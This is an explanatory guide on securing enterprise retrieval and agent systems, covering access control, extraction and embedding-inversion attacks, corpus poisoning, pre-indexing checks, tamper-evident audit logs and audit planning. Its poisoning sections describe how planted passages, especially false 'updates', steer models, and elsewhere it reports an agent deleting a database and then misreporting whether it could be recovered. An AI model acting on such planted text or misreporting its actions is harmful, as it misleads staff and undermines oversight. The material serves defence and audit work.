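### Models trained on restricted documents

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, such as a firm's own documents. This spreads the information through the model's parameters, so there are no separate chunks to filter. An employee could then get restricted facts from the model in paraphrase, even without an attack.

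Bhatt and colleagues apply their rule here as well, so a person may use the fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training data. If the invented firm trained a model on all 50,000 documents, a single board paper among them would exclude the clerk. To let all 400 employees use the model, the firm could train it only on documents that everyone may read, which are probably the least useful.

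Finding the best balance between including many users and including many documents is computationally hard, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. They treat each existing ACL as a candidate group, collect all the documents that everyone in the group may read, and add anyone else who may read them all. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning. If no fine-tuned model is open to everyone in a conversation, the system has to fall back on a general one.

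### Learning what is in the index

Three kinds of attack get information from an index without directly opening a forbidden document. Membership inference determines whether a particular item is in the index. Text extraction recovers content through repeated questions. Embedding inversion reconstructs text from the numerical vectors stored in the index.

A document's presence in the index can itself be sensitive information. An employee who finds out that the index contains a disciplinary letter about a colleague learns something important without reading the letter. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who infer a document's presence from features of the answers, such as the system's confidence. Filtering by permission before the search largely prevents this for documents the user may not read, because they can't affect the answer.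 Filtering after the search is riskier, because an employee who asks for ten results about a colleague and gets two may infer that restricted documents exist.

*LeakDojo* (2026) defines a text extraction attack as one in which the attacker tries to recover as many chunks as possible without knowing how the system works. Filtering by permission limits this to documents the attacker may search. It does not protect a document, such as a licensed market report, when a firm wants the people searching it to get answers but not obtain its contents.

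Output filters are weak protection in those cases. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removed any run of eight words or word pieces matching a protected source. It eliminated longer word-for-word copying, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system using the model Qwen3-8B. The figure after one question was only 3.3%, so a test with single questions would have greatly overstated the guard's protection. Limiting how many related questions one person can ask may help more, but it will also frustrate legitimate users.

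Embedding inversion requires access to the embeddings themselves, for example through a stolen backup. A program called Vec2Text guesses a passage, computes its embedding, compares that with the stolen one and revises the guess until the two are close. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) used Vec2Text on records that databases had only marked as deleted, which hid them from searches but left their embeddings on disk. From 98 biographies of real people, the attack recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the locations.

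Vec2Text recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, whose medical shorthand it had not learned. Liu and colleagues warn that a low score like this reflects a weak attack rather than a strong defence. A firm with specialised documents shouldn't rely on such a score, because an attacker could later train a better program and use it on the same stolen file.

Encryption works better. Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted the embeddings and destroyed the key when someone deleted the records, which reduced recovery to zero. The process took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records. It fails if a copy of the key survives, and ordinary deletion from a small database can leave the key readable on disk. The invented firm should therefore check the index files, the backups and wherever it kept the keys before it tells a former employee that it has erased their file.

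### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a system reveals. A randomised method *M* satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two collections *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs *S*:

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*]

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. With ε = 10, the factor can be as high as about 22,000, so the worst-case guarantee is very weak.

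Some defences of this kind only slightly reduce the system's usefulness. Liu and colleagues report on a private index by Abouelenein and Torki that reduced the accuracy of membership inference from 70.22% to 53.60%, close to the 50% that guessing would achieve in a balanced test. Accuracy on the system's real task fell by 2.6%. Other defences reduce usefulness much more. One method that adds noise as the model chooses each word stopped producing usable text at ε between 0.01 and 0.05. Another, Private-RAG, answers hundreds of queries at ε of about 10 by permanently removing a document from search once people have used it too often, so the invented firm would lose its most useful contracts from search first.

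The guarantee also covers one record at a time, but a company secret may appear in many. For a group of *k* related records, ε becomes *k* times as large. If 20 documents describe the same planned merger, a method with ε = 1 for each document guarantees only ε = 20 for the merger, so including those documents could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to 485 million. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that protecting such groups properly would require so much noise that a fine-tuned model would be useless in practice.

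Differential privacy works better for questions about many documents at once, such as how long suppliers usually wait for payment. But the accounts agent needs the exact payment terms in one contract, and noise strong enough to hide that contract's influence would hide the terms too.

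## Checking what enters the document index

The firm has to control what goes into its index as well as who can read it, because permissions don't check whether a document is true. If the clerk may open a letter that contains a false payment date, every permission check passes and the agent repeats the date.

### How a planted document changes an answer

Corpus poisoning means adding documents to a search index so that a model gives the answer an attacker wants. According to Mu and colleagues, a planted text must meet two conditions. The search must return the text for the target question, and the text must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer rather than one based on its other input or its training.

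Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated, in *PoisonedRAG*, that an attacker can change a system's answers by planting texts in its document collection. They used three public collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, with 100 questions for each, and planted five texts per question. The attack did not require reading the collection or querying the model. With Google's PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions for the three collections.

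Both conditions mattered. In the smallest collection, passages built only to be retrieved filled almost all the search results but produced the false answer 1% of the time. False passages written without regard to retrieval filled about half the results and produced the false answer 69% of the time.

Each search returned five passages, so the planted texts could fill all five places. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones in the results. Later researchers have tested whether an attack can succeed with one planted text.

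### Results with newer models

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted one passage per question and tested eight models. They used only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. The ranges below cover three collections.

| What the planted passage did | Mistral-7B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated the false answer | 61–73% | 40–66% | 30–46% |
| Called the correct answer a mistake | 86–94% | 62–77% | 31–44% |
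| Claimed that the information had been updated | 70–85% | 80–91% | 69–91% |
| Told the model what to answer | 41–57% | 91–99% | 53–57% |

GPT-5.5 resisted plain falsehoods better than the older models but still accepted most false updates. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can use its training to reject a false statement, but can't easily tell whether a fact has changed since it was trained. A notice that a supplier has changed its bank account is one such update, and the model has probably never seen even the old account number.

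These rates are probably too high, because the researchers counted every response that contained the false answer, even those that mentioned it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured the difference in *Prevented is Not Protected*, using a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. With one planted passage, 60 of 100 responses contained the false answer, but a second model classified only 35 as endorsing it and nine as unclear.

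*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) put planted documents directly into the prompt, so it tested only whether they influence the model. The attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 14 of 15 with Llama 4. The samples are small, but they support the finding that resistance varies greatly between models.

### Lies, instructions, old documents and mistakes

Documents can mislead even when no attacker is involved. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), written by members of a financial software foundation, warns that poor document hygiene can bring biased, outdated or incorrect information into answers.

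| Problem | Example in the invented firm | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fact | A forged letter gives a new bank account for a supplier | Confirm the claim through an independent source |
| Hidden instruction | Invisible text in a PDF tells the agent to search for salaries | Compare the extracted text with the visible page |
| Outdated document | Last year's contract gives 60 days to pay, but the new one gives 30 | Track versions and expiry dates |
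| Honest error | A colleague types 13 days instead of 30 | Have the document's owner review and correct it |

A check for forgeries would not catch last year's contract, which is genuine, and a check on who wrote a document would not catch the typing error, because the colleague was allowed to make the edit. A scan for hidden text can miss an instruction written in visible text, so the firm still needs to limit what untrusted text can make the agent do.

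### Checks before indexing

Researchers have studied how to plant malicious documents much more than how to keep them out. In their survey, Xu and colleagues found that 42 of 64 attack studies describe attacks that begin by corrupting the stored content. Only four of 56 defence studies describe ways to protect that content or trace bad answers back to it. Firms therefore have to rely largely on ordinary document management.

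Checking a document on arrival is easier than finding a forgery later. If the invented firm inspected 1,000 of its 50,000 documents at random, it would have a 2% chance of finding any particular forgery.

| Check, in order | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source approval | Documents from unapproved sites, mailboxes and folders | False documents in an approved folder |
| Named owner | Documents that nobody is responsible for | Errors the owner doesn't notice |
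| Write permissions | Additions by people who have no reason to make them | A deceived or dishonest colleague, or a stolen login |
| Malware and hidden-text scans | Harmful files and text that readers can't see | Visible lies and instructions |
| Version and hash | Changes made after approval | A document that was false when approved |
| Quarantine | Suspicious claims, if someone verifies them | Claims that don't trigger a review |
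| Expiry and deletion | Old documents and known forgeries | Facts that change before the review date |

Source approval means giving the indexing software a list of places it may read. The supplier mailbox should not be on the list, because anyone can send mail to it. The firm should also keep the agent's own summaries out of the index. If the agent summarised a forged letter and the software indexed the summary, the next search would find two documents that seemed to confirm each other. Xu and colleagues also describe attacks that plant records in an agent's memory and affect what it does in later sessions.

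Each document needs a named owner who can say whether it is still correct. Write permissions should be narrower than read permissions. For example, 40 people at a firm might need to read the purchasing folder, but only six might need to add files to it.

The malware scan protects the computers that open a file but doesn't check whether the contents are true. Software can check for hidden text by turning each page into an image, reading the image with character recognition, and comparing the result with the text extracted from the file. If the extracted text includes a paragraph that is missing from the image, someone should look at it.

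A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Even a one-letter change produces a different hash, so the indexing software can detect whether a contract has changed since its approval. The software should store the hash with the document's version, source, owner and approval date. This record of a document's origin and changes is its provenance. When the owner approves a new version, the software also has to remove the old chunks from the search, or the agent may retrieve last year's terms alongside this year's.

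Quarantine keeps a document out of the searchable index until it passes review. Suppose the firm adds or changes 150 documents a day and a review takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take seven and a half hours. Reviewing only the 12 that came from outside or contained bank details would take 36 minutes.

A document should drop out of search on its expiry date until the owner confirms it. Deleting a document has to remove its chunks, cached answers and summaries as well as the original file. *AI Insights* notes that removing information from a retrieval system is still much easier than making a trained model forget it.

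### A forged letter about bank details

Suppose a fraudster emails the invented firm a PDF on the stationery supplier's letterhead, with a new account number and a claim that the supplier has changed banks. The clerk believes it and saves the PDF in the purchasing folder.

1. Source approval keeps the email itself out of the index. The purchasing folder is an approved source, so the saved copy moves on to the next check.
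2. The purchasing manager owns the folder and gets a notice about the new file, but doesn't open it.
3. The clerk is one of the six people who may add files there, so the write permission check passes.
4. The scans find no malware or hidden text, because the lie is in plain view.
5. The file is new, so there is no earlier hash to compare it with.
6. Software finds an account number in the text and compares it with the supplier's record. The numbers differ, so the letter goes into quarantine.
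7. The purchasing manager phones the supplier, using the number in the firm's records instead of the one on the letter. The supplier has not changed banks.
8. The manager deletes the letter from the folder too, so that the next indexing run doesn't pick it up again.

Without the quarantine rule, the letter would have entered the index. A search for the supplier's bank details would probably rank it near the top, because it is about little else. The payment rule would still block a payment to the new account. But the agent might tell the clerk that the supplier had changed banks, and the clerk might ask a colleague to update the record. After that, the payment rule would allow payments to the fraudster.

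The firm should therefore require the phone call before anyone changes a supplier's record, whatever the agent answers. The indexing software could also mask account numbers in every document, so that no search could return one.

### Filtering the search results

Some false documents will pass every check on arrival, but combining keyword search with embedding search can make them harder to retrieve. On a collection of 67,941 security documents, Thornton found that the combination cut successful retrieval of a planted pair of documents from 19 of 50 attempts to none. When attackers designed their texts for both kinds of search, 20% to 44% of attempts succeeded. In a sample of Wikipedia articles, the search returned the planted pair every time, with or without keyword search, so a firm would have to test this defence on its own documents.

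Other filters look for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. Dahal and Xiong tested two such detectors on HotpotQA, a public set of questions that often require facts from more than one article. With one planted passage per question, each detector caught 59 of the 60 responses that contained the false answer. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96. A planted passage is easy to spot when its score differs from the others, but not when most of the results are planted.

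### Isolating and comparing passages

RobustRAG, the system in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. One false passage can then affect only one answer. For multiple-choice questions, the system can take a vote. If an attacker can plant at most *m* passages, the result is safe when, among the remaining passages:

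votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > *m*

Suppose a search about payment terms returns ten passages and the firm wants protection against two planted ones. If the other eight give seven votes for 30 days and one for 60 days, two false votes can't overturn the lead of six. If they split five to three, two false votes could create a tie, so the guarantee fails. For free-text answers, RobustRAG counts keywords instead of votes and has the model write a final answer from the common ones.

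*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead of several defences. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on 100 HotpotQA questions, except for the running times, which are for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| System | How it handles passages | Correct answers, no attack | Correct answers, PoisonedRAG attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | Reads them together | 81% | 2% | 1.0× |
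| RobustRAG | Isolates them and combines keywords | 43% | 8% | 3.4× |
| Astute RAG | Compares them with the model's own knowledge | 75% | 44% | 1.6× |
| TrustRAG | Removes suspicious clusters, then compares the rest with the model's knowledge | 77% | 75% | 1.9× |
| ShieldRAG | Searches again for evidence about each possible answer, and uses the model's knowledge | 86% | 82% | 4.8× |

On HotpotQA, isolation nearly halved the number of correct answers when there was no attack, probably because many of the questions need facts from two passages. On the other two question sets, the loss was 11 percentage points. Isolation also depends on sound passages outnumbering planted ones. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B and a mixture of attacks, it reduced attack success from 33% to 22% with one planted text per question, but only from 88% to 84% with five.

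The last three systems in the table do better partly because GPT-4o could answer 82% of the questions correctly without any documents. A model could not do this for questions about the firm's contracts, so these defences would probably recover fewer correct answers there. Even on public facts, the benefit depends on the model. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that Astute RAG cut the success rate of false updates to between 4% and 8% with GPT-5.2, but left it between 52% and 77% with GPT-5-mini.

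Attackers can also rewrite planted texts to pass a filter. When Wei and colleagues tested this against ShieldRAG's filter, attack success rose from 20% to 27%.

The harm a defence does to ordinary answers can be hard to measure. In tests by Dahal and Xiong, an adapted version of TrustRAG reduced endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 11%. But when they ran it on 200 questions without an attack, the judging model could not classify 147 of the answers as correct or incorrect. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 61%.

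### Weighting passages by provenance

Fluent false documents look much like genuine ones, so Xu and colleagues recommend relying more on signals such as provenance than on unusual wording. One system in their survey, RA-RAG, gives more weight to credible sources. The invented firm could assign a signed contract a weight of five and a saved email attachment a weight of one. If the contract allows 30 days to pay and three attachments allow only seven, the 30-day term has the higher total weight, five to three.

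An attacker who planted six attachments would win by six to five. The firm could prevent this by counting all unverified attachments as one source. That would not help if someone replaced the contract itself, so the weighting works only if write permissions and hash checks protect the contracts folder.

Checking a passage against the majority also requires several documents on the same point, and the payment terms for a small supplier may appear in only one contract. If an attachment contradicts that contract, the agent should show the clerk both passages with their sources and dates, and leave the clerk to check with the contract's owner.

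## Keeping records that show who did what

The firm may not discover for weeks that an agent relied on the wrong document. By then the prompt is gone and someone may have replaced the contract, so an investigator has only the records the firm's software made at the time.

### The record of one payment

Suppose the finance manager approves only £1,200 of the £1,290 that the accounts agent requested for order 1203. In this invented example, the full record would look like this:

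| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating person | The accounts clerk, staff number 217 | Who asked for the work? |
| Agent and version | Accounts agent 3.4, and the model version that the provider reported | Which software acted? |
| Task grant | Grant 882: pay this morning's invoices, up to £5,000 each, until 5 p.m. | What had the clerk delegated? |
| Prompt reference | Prompt 7714 and its hash | What text did the model receive? |
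| Retrieved text | Supplier's email of 09:12; contract 455, version 2, part 7 of 9 | Which documents could have influenced the agent? |
| Tool arguments | Order 1203, account ending 4471, £1,290 | What did the agent try to do? |
| Permission decision | ASK, under version 12 of the payment rule: £90 more than the order | What did the rules say? |
| Approval | Finance manager, 09:58, for £1,200 only | Who accepted or changed the request? |
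| Result | The payment system accepted £1,200 at 09:59, as payment 3306 | What did the tool report? |
| Actual effect | £1,200 left the bank account at 14:20 | What changed? |

The version numbers matter because documents and software change. If the purchasing team replaces contract 455 next week and the record gives only the contract's number, an investigator will find the new contract instead of the one the agent read.

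OpenAI's minimum list for agent logs is similar. It includes "relevant context" but doesn't mention document or chunk versions. It lists an action's result and its material effect separately, because a payment that times out may still have gone through. The firm should therefore take the material effect from the bank's records. Recording both also lets investigators distinguish a harmful attempt that a rule blocked from one that succeeded.

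### Why the agent's explanation is not enough

An investigator could ask the agent why it requested £1,290. The model would probably give a plausible answer, but it would generate that answer as new text rather than retrieve it from a record of its reasons. Replit's agent, for instance, gave unreliable information about whether the database it had deleted could be recovered. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful explanations in models' step-by-step reasoning.

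*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also warns that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In the paper's design, the harness writes every record to a store that the agent can't change.

The harness also has to track where text came from without relying on the text itself. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study by Kekatos and colleagues in which one planted line defeated a simple check of data sources in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. For example, a supplier could write "source: purchasing system" in an email, but the harness can record that the email came from the mailbox tool.

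An investigator can still use the agent's explanation as a lead, as long as the log marks it as model output. System records can't fully explain a decision either. Ojewale and colleagues point out that these records show the order of events but not what caused them. The payment record shows that part 7 of the contract was in the prompt before the agent requested £1,290, but not whether it affected the request.

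### Matching entries from different systems

No single system keeps a complete record. According to OpenAI, an access gateway's log shows what an agent attempted and under what authority, and monitoring on the machine shows the state of the agent's program. The harness's log can often show why the agent acted and which credentials it used. The fictional firm also needs logs from its document service and payment system.

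Matching log entries from different systems by time is unreliable, because clocks differ and the agent may make two payments of £1,200 in the same minute. Every system should therefore record the same identifier for the task, and each tool call and payment needs its own identifier.

A Model Context Protocol proposal with final status documents how to pass such identifiers between an agent and its tools. Each request can carry them in the `_meta` metadata field, under the fixed names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. If one product added its own prefix to these names, other products might not recognise them, and the firm could no longer match the logs. Anyone can copy an identifier, so it doesn't prove who sent the request.

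### OpenTelemetry's fields for generative AI

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, including traces, which follow one request through several programs. Its *Gen AI* page lists fields for generative AI, which cover about half of the payment record.

| Part of the payment record | OpenTelemetry field | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Depends on the software |
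| Prompt | `gen_ai.input.messages` | No |
| Retrieved documents | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | No |
| Tool arguments and result | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
| Initiating person, task grant, permission decision, approval and actual effect | None in the generative-AI list | No |

With the default settings, the trace could show that the agent called the payment tool but not whom it paid or how much. The firm would have to turn on the optional fields and add others for the items in the last row. Each retrieved document in an OpenTelemetry trace should have at least an identifier and a relevance score, so the firm could include the version and chunk number in the identifier.

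The field names may also change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June, and that this repository had no official release by 21 August. The firm should therefore record which version of the fields it uses. It should also check whether its monitoring software keeps only a sample of traces. A sample is enough to measure speed, but it may not include the disputed payment.

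### What a log of tool calls misses in a long task

Between tool calls in a long task, the harness condenses old parts of the conversation, saves facts to memory, passes work to sub-agents and restores earlier states after errors. Shah and Kathrotia call these steps state transfers and propose recording each one.

Suppose the clerk tells the agent not to pay a supplier until the two firms have settled a dispute. If the harness loses that instruction when it condenses the conversation, the agent may pay the supplier anyway. The tool log would show an ordinary payment, but a record of the condensing step, with the user's instructions before and after, would show where the instruction disappeared. Such losses may be common. Shah and Kathrotia report that condensing methods kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints on ConPACT, a set of tests for this problem.

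One study compared several kinds of log on 240 multi-step runs. Half the runs contained deliberately introduced faults, such as lost instructions, or approvals that the agent reused after a rollback.

| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry generative-AI traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
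| State transfers, with fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields that would reveal them, so a firm's results on real work will probably be worse. The last two rows differ because the harness had paraphrased some instructions. Fixed checks can't compare these, so checking them takes an extra call to a model.

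The most useful fields linked each piece of text to its source. Without them, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

Keeping these records takes little time or storage. The median time to write a record was 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for most types and 81.6 microseconds for records of condensing. Records averaged 524 bytes, so if the accounts agent makes roughly 200 tool calls a day, keeping one record per call would take up about 100 kilobytes a day.

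### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A log is weak evidence if someone can change it without leaving a trace. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. The payment might produce this chain, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
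|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent requests £1,290 for order 1203 | Fixed starting value | 7a1c |
| 2 | Finance manager approves £1,200 | 7a1c | e04b |
| 3 | Payment system accepts £1,200 | e04b | 51d9 |
| 4 | Bank confirms £1,200 | 51d9 | c3f2 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to say that the manager approved £1,290. The entry no longer produces the hash e04b, so a check of the chain fails there. If the person also replaces e04b with the correct hash for the new text, the check fails at entry 3, which still gives e04b as the previous hash. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every later hash.

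Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can do this, because the calculation needs no secret. They can also delete entries 3 and 4, since entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but a chain on its own can't confirm that.

The firm can use an outside anchor to detect both kinds of tampering. The anchor is a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries, kept where the log's administrators can't change it, for example with an independent timestamping service. If the anchor records four entries and a latest hash of c3f2, neither the shortened log nor the recalculated one will match. If the firm anchors the log hourly, someone could still remove entries made since the last anchor without being detected.

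Neither a chain nor an anchor can reveal an event that the software never logged. If the agent makes a payment through a route that bypasses the logging software, the chain still looks complete. OpenTelemetry (2026) describes a similar problem in monitoring, where an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The firm can find missing payments by comparing the log with its bank statement, and missing document reads by comparing it with the document service's log. If the credential broker is the only route to the payment system, the firm can also require the broker to log each payment before sending it and to refuse any payment it can't log.

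### AuditWeave and the audit-trail proposal

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library that stores events in a hash chain. An event can be a source, a retrieval, a data transformation, an inference (a model's output), a decision or an attestation (a person's sign-off). Each event links to the ones it depends on, so an auditor can trace a decision back to its source documents. The library has no event type specifically for actions such as payments, so the firm would probably record them as decisions.

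Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds it took to add the data to an ordinary list. Nakrani notes that a model call or a search typically takes far longer, tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

Nakrani also tested 2,000 alterations, 500 each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting an event, and the library detected them all. Hash chains are designed to reveal such changes, so the tests mainly show that the code works as intended. They did not cover an attacker who recalculates the whole chain. Nakrani leaves external anchors to future work and assumes that the software records events accurately.

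Shah and Kathrotia describe Agent Flight Recorder, a logging system for agents that can anchor its records on a public ledger. Its hash-chained log adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues published a broader proposal that follows a model from selection and testing through deployment to any later incidents. It has three layers. The capture layer collects events from technical systems and lets people record approvals, exceptions and their reasons. The storage layer keeps these in an append-only log, usually with a hash chain. The use layer lets auditors check the chain, filter events and export evidence.

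In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to establish which model version and prompt templates were in use and who approved them. Recording similar details for the accounts agent would show who installed version 3.4 and who approved version 12 of the payment rule.

Ojewale and colleagues built a working version of their proposal but report no measurements of its speed or tests of tamper detection. AuditWeave therefore provides better evidence about performance overhead, while Ojewale and colleagues give a fuller account of the decisions a firm should record.

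### Limiting what the log reveals

A log of full prompts, like a cached answer, can expose parts of documents to people who have no permission to open them. It also contains every question the clerk asked. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using such records to justify monitoring staff.

The firm can keep most text out of the main log by recording references instead. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives developers three options: leave out prompts and outputs (the default), include them in the trace, or store them elsewhere and record a reference. It recommends separate storage for live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes. In the payment record, the number 7714 identifies a prompt that the firm could keep in a store with tighter access controls.

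A hash can reveal short or predictable text. If the log contains the hash of a salary in whole pounds, someone could hash every number up to 200,000 in well under a second and find the match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can test this way without the secret key.

Redaction removes details that an investigator is unlikely to need, such as all but the last four digits of an account number. It has to happen before the software adds an entry to the chain, because editing the entry later would break it. An automatic redactor will probably miss some sensitive text, so the firm still needs to restrict access. It could allow only two named investigators to open stored prompts, and log each time they do. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest recording who exports evidence and when.

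Storing prompts separately from the log lets the firm delete a prompt without editing the log, because the prompt's reference and hash stay in the chain. The invented firm might delete prompts after 90 days and keep payment records for several years, subject to any legal duty to keep either for longer. If suppliers sometimes take four months to report a missing payment, 90 days is too short, because the prompt will be gone before anyone investigates. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping text that has contributed to an agent's long-term memory for as long as the memory itself, so that investigators can trace a false memory to its source.

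## Planning an audit of a retrieval system

Before a firm launches a document search, its developers normally evaluate it, for example by asking a set of questions and counting the correct answers. In an audit, someone who did not build the system gathers enough evidence to judge whether it meets requirements set in advance, and explains their reasoning.

### What an audit adds to an evaluation

Suppose the developers at the invented firm report that the search answered 188 of 200 questions correctly, or 94%. That figure doesn't show who chose the questions, who judged the answers or whether 94% is good enough for paying suppliers. If the developers ran every search from an account that can open all 50,000 documents, the evaluation could not have revealed a permission error.

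The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) calls for organisations that use AI services to have an independent assessment at least once a year. The people who manage the AI system should not influence the assessment, and the organisation should not rely only on its provider's audits. At the invented firm, the finance manager owns the accounts agent and the IT manager runs the index, so neither should lead the audit. An outside auditor or a colleague from another department with the right skills could do it.

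The auditor judges each control against a stated requirement, called an audit criterion. "Every passage in the results comes from a document that the person searching could open at that moment" is testable because a single counterexample shows that the system failed. "The search protects confidential documents" is too vague to test.

The evidence should preferably come from a source that the team under audit can't change. The document service's log is better evidence than a screenshot of the permission settings supplied by the index team, because the log covers the whole period rather than one moment and a different team keeps it. The conclusion should address each criterion separately. A finding that live permission checks worked but cached answers leaked gives the finance manager more to act on than an overall rating of "satisfactory".

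### Control design and control operation

A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect the problem when it works as intended. It operates effectively if it worked as intended throughout the period under audit. Auditors usually check the design first, because a badly designed control can miss the problem even when it works as intended.

For example, a cached answer bypasses the firm's live permission check. The check's log would show no problem, so the auditor would have to find this flaw by studying the design.

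Permission labels can fail in operation even when their design is sound. Suppose the index should update its labels every four hours. The log should contain 1,824 updates for the 304 days from 1 January to 31 October, but it contains 1,776. The missing 48 are all from eight days in August, when the update job stopped after someone changed a password. The job is working again when the auditor visits. An auditor who examined one day chosen at random would have a 97% chance of missing the failure.

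The auditor would then look at the live checks for those eight days. If they all ran, they would have blocked anyone whose access the firm had withdrawn, and the failure probably exposed nothing. The auditor should still report it, because the firm was relying on one control instead of two without noticing.

### From a business decision to a list of risks

Planning starts with the decision that the system supports. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the accounting firm's guidance on auditing IT controls, cites COSO, a group of US accounting and auditing associations, on when management relies on AI. Management does so if it uses the output to perform a control without sufficiently repeating or independently checking the work.

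The firm relies on the search if the clerk asks it when a supplier's invoice is due and schedules the payment from the answer. If the clerk first reads the payment terms in the contract, a wrong answer wastes only a minute. The auditor should watch how clerks actually work, because they may have stopped opening contracts even if the written procedure requires it.

The auditor then draws the data flow, including every place where software copies a document's text. For the accounts agent, the text passes from the document system through extraction into chunks and embeddings, then into the index, the prompt and the model provider's servers. Caches, logs and backups may also hold copies. For each copy, the auditor checks who can read it, whether it keeps the original permissions, and how long it remains after someone deletes the original.

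Each part of the diagram needs a named owner inside the firm, even if a supplier runs it. For instance, the purchasing manager owns the contracts folder, and the IT manager owns the index, which a hosting company runs. BDO advises auditors to work out which controls the firm performs and which its suppliers perform. The traditional groups of IT controls (user access, program changes, computer operations and program development) still apply, but may also have to cover data pipelines, models and agents. One of BDO's checks is whether the firm's regular access reviews include its agents, which a review that starts from the staff list would miss.

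The auditor can then rank the risks. FINOS describes several that affect retrieval systems in particular. A model may contradict the passage it retrieved, or omit an exception because the document was too long for the prompt. New documents can change which passages the search finds, and the model's provider may change the model without telling its customers.

An auditor should rank risks by how much harm they cause as well as how often they occur. Suppose outdated payment terms cost the firm one late-payment charge of £200 a month, or £2,400 a year. A leak of the salary file might cost £60,000 but happen only once in ten years, an average of £6,000 a year. The leak ranks higher even though the firm may never have had one. These estimates are rough, so the auditor should also give weight to irreversible harm. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends planning audits by risk and repeating them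 after significant changes.

### Requesting evidence

An auditor sampling documents or searches first needs a complete list of them. For AI tools and plugins, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to obtain a full inventory and compare it with other records, such as architecture diagrams. The same approach works for an index. Suppose the firm's index contains 50,000 documents, but the document system lists only 49,660 of them. The other 340 are old contracts that someone deleted from the document system without removing their chunks from the index. A sample taken from the document system's list would never include them.

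The auditor should request records early. If the firm deletes stored prompts after 90 days and the audit begins on 2 November, every prompt from before 4 August will already be gone. Rerunning the old prompts would not replace those records because, as FINOS notes, a model can give different answers to the same input. The firm could set aside a protected sample of prompts and answers each month.

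### An audit plan for the accounts agent's index

The plan below covers the invented firm's main risks, with the most serious first.

| Risk | Control | Criterion | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk receives text from a forbidden document | Permission labels and live checks | The person searching could open every source at that moment | Search log and permission history | Compare the two, and search from a restricted account |
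| A cached answer reveals a board paper | A source list stored with each answer | Only people who may open every source receive the stored answer | Cache settings and log | Ask the same question as the finance manager, then as the clerk |
| A forged letter enters the index | Quarantine for documents with bank details | No unverified account number is searchable | Quarantine log and records of phone calls | Submit a marked test letter |
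| The agent uses old payment terms | Version tracking and deletion | Only the current contract is searchable | Document list and index list | Compare the lists |
| An answer contradicts its source | The clerk sees the passage beside the answer | Every stated payment term matches the passage | Stored answers and passages | Have a second person compare them |
| The model changes without notice | Tests before each new version goes live | No untested version answers staff questions | Model versions and test dates | Match each version to a completed test |

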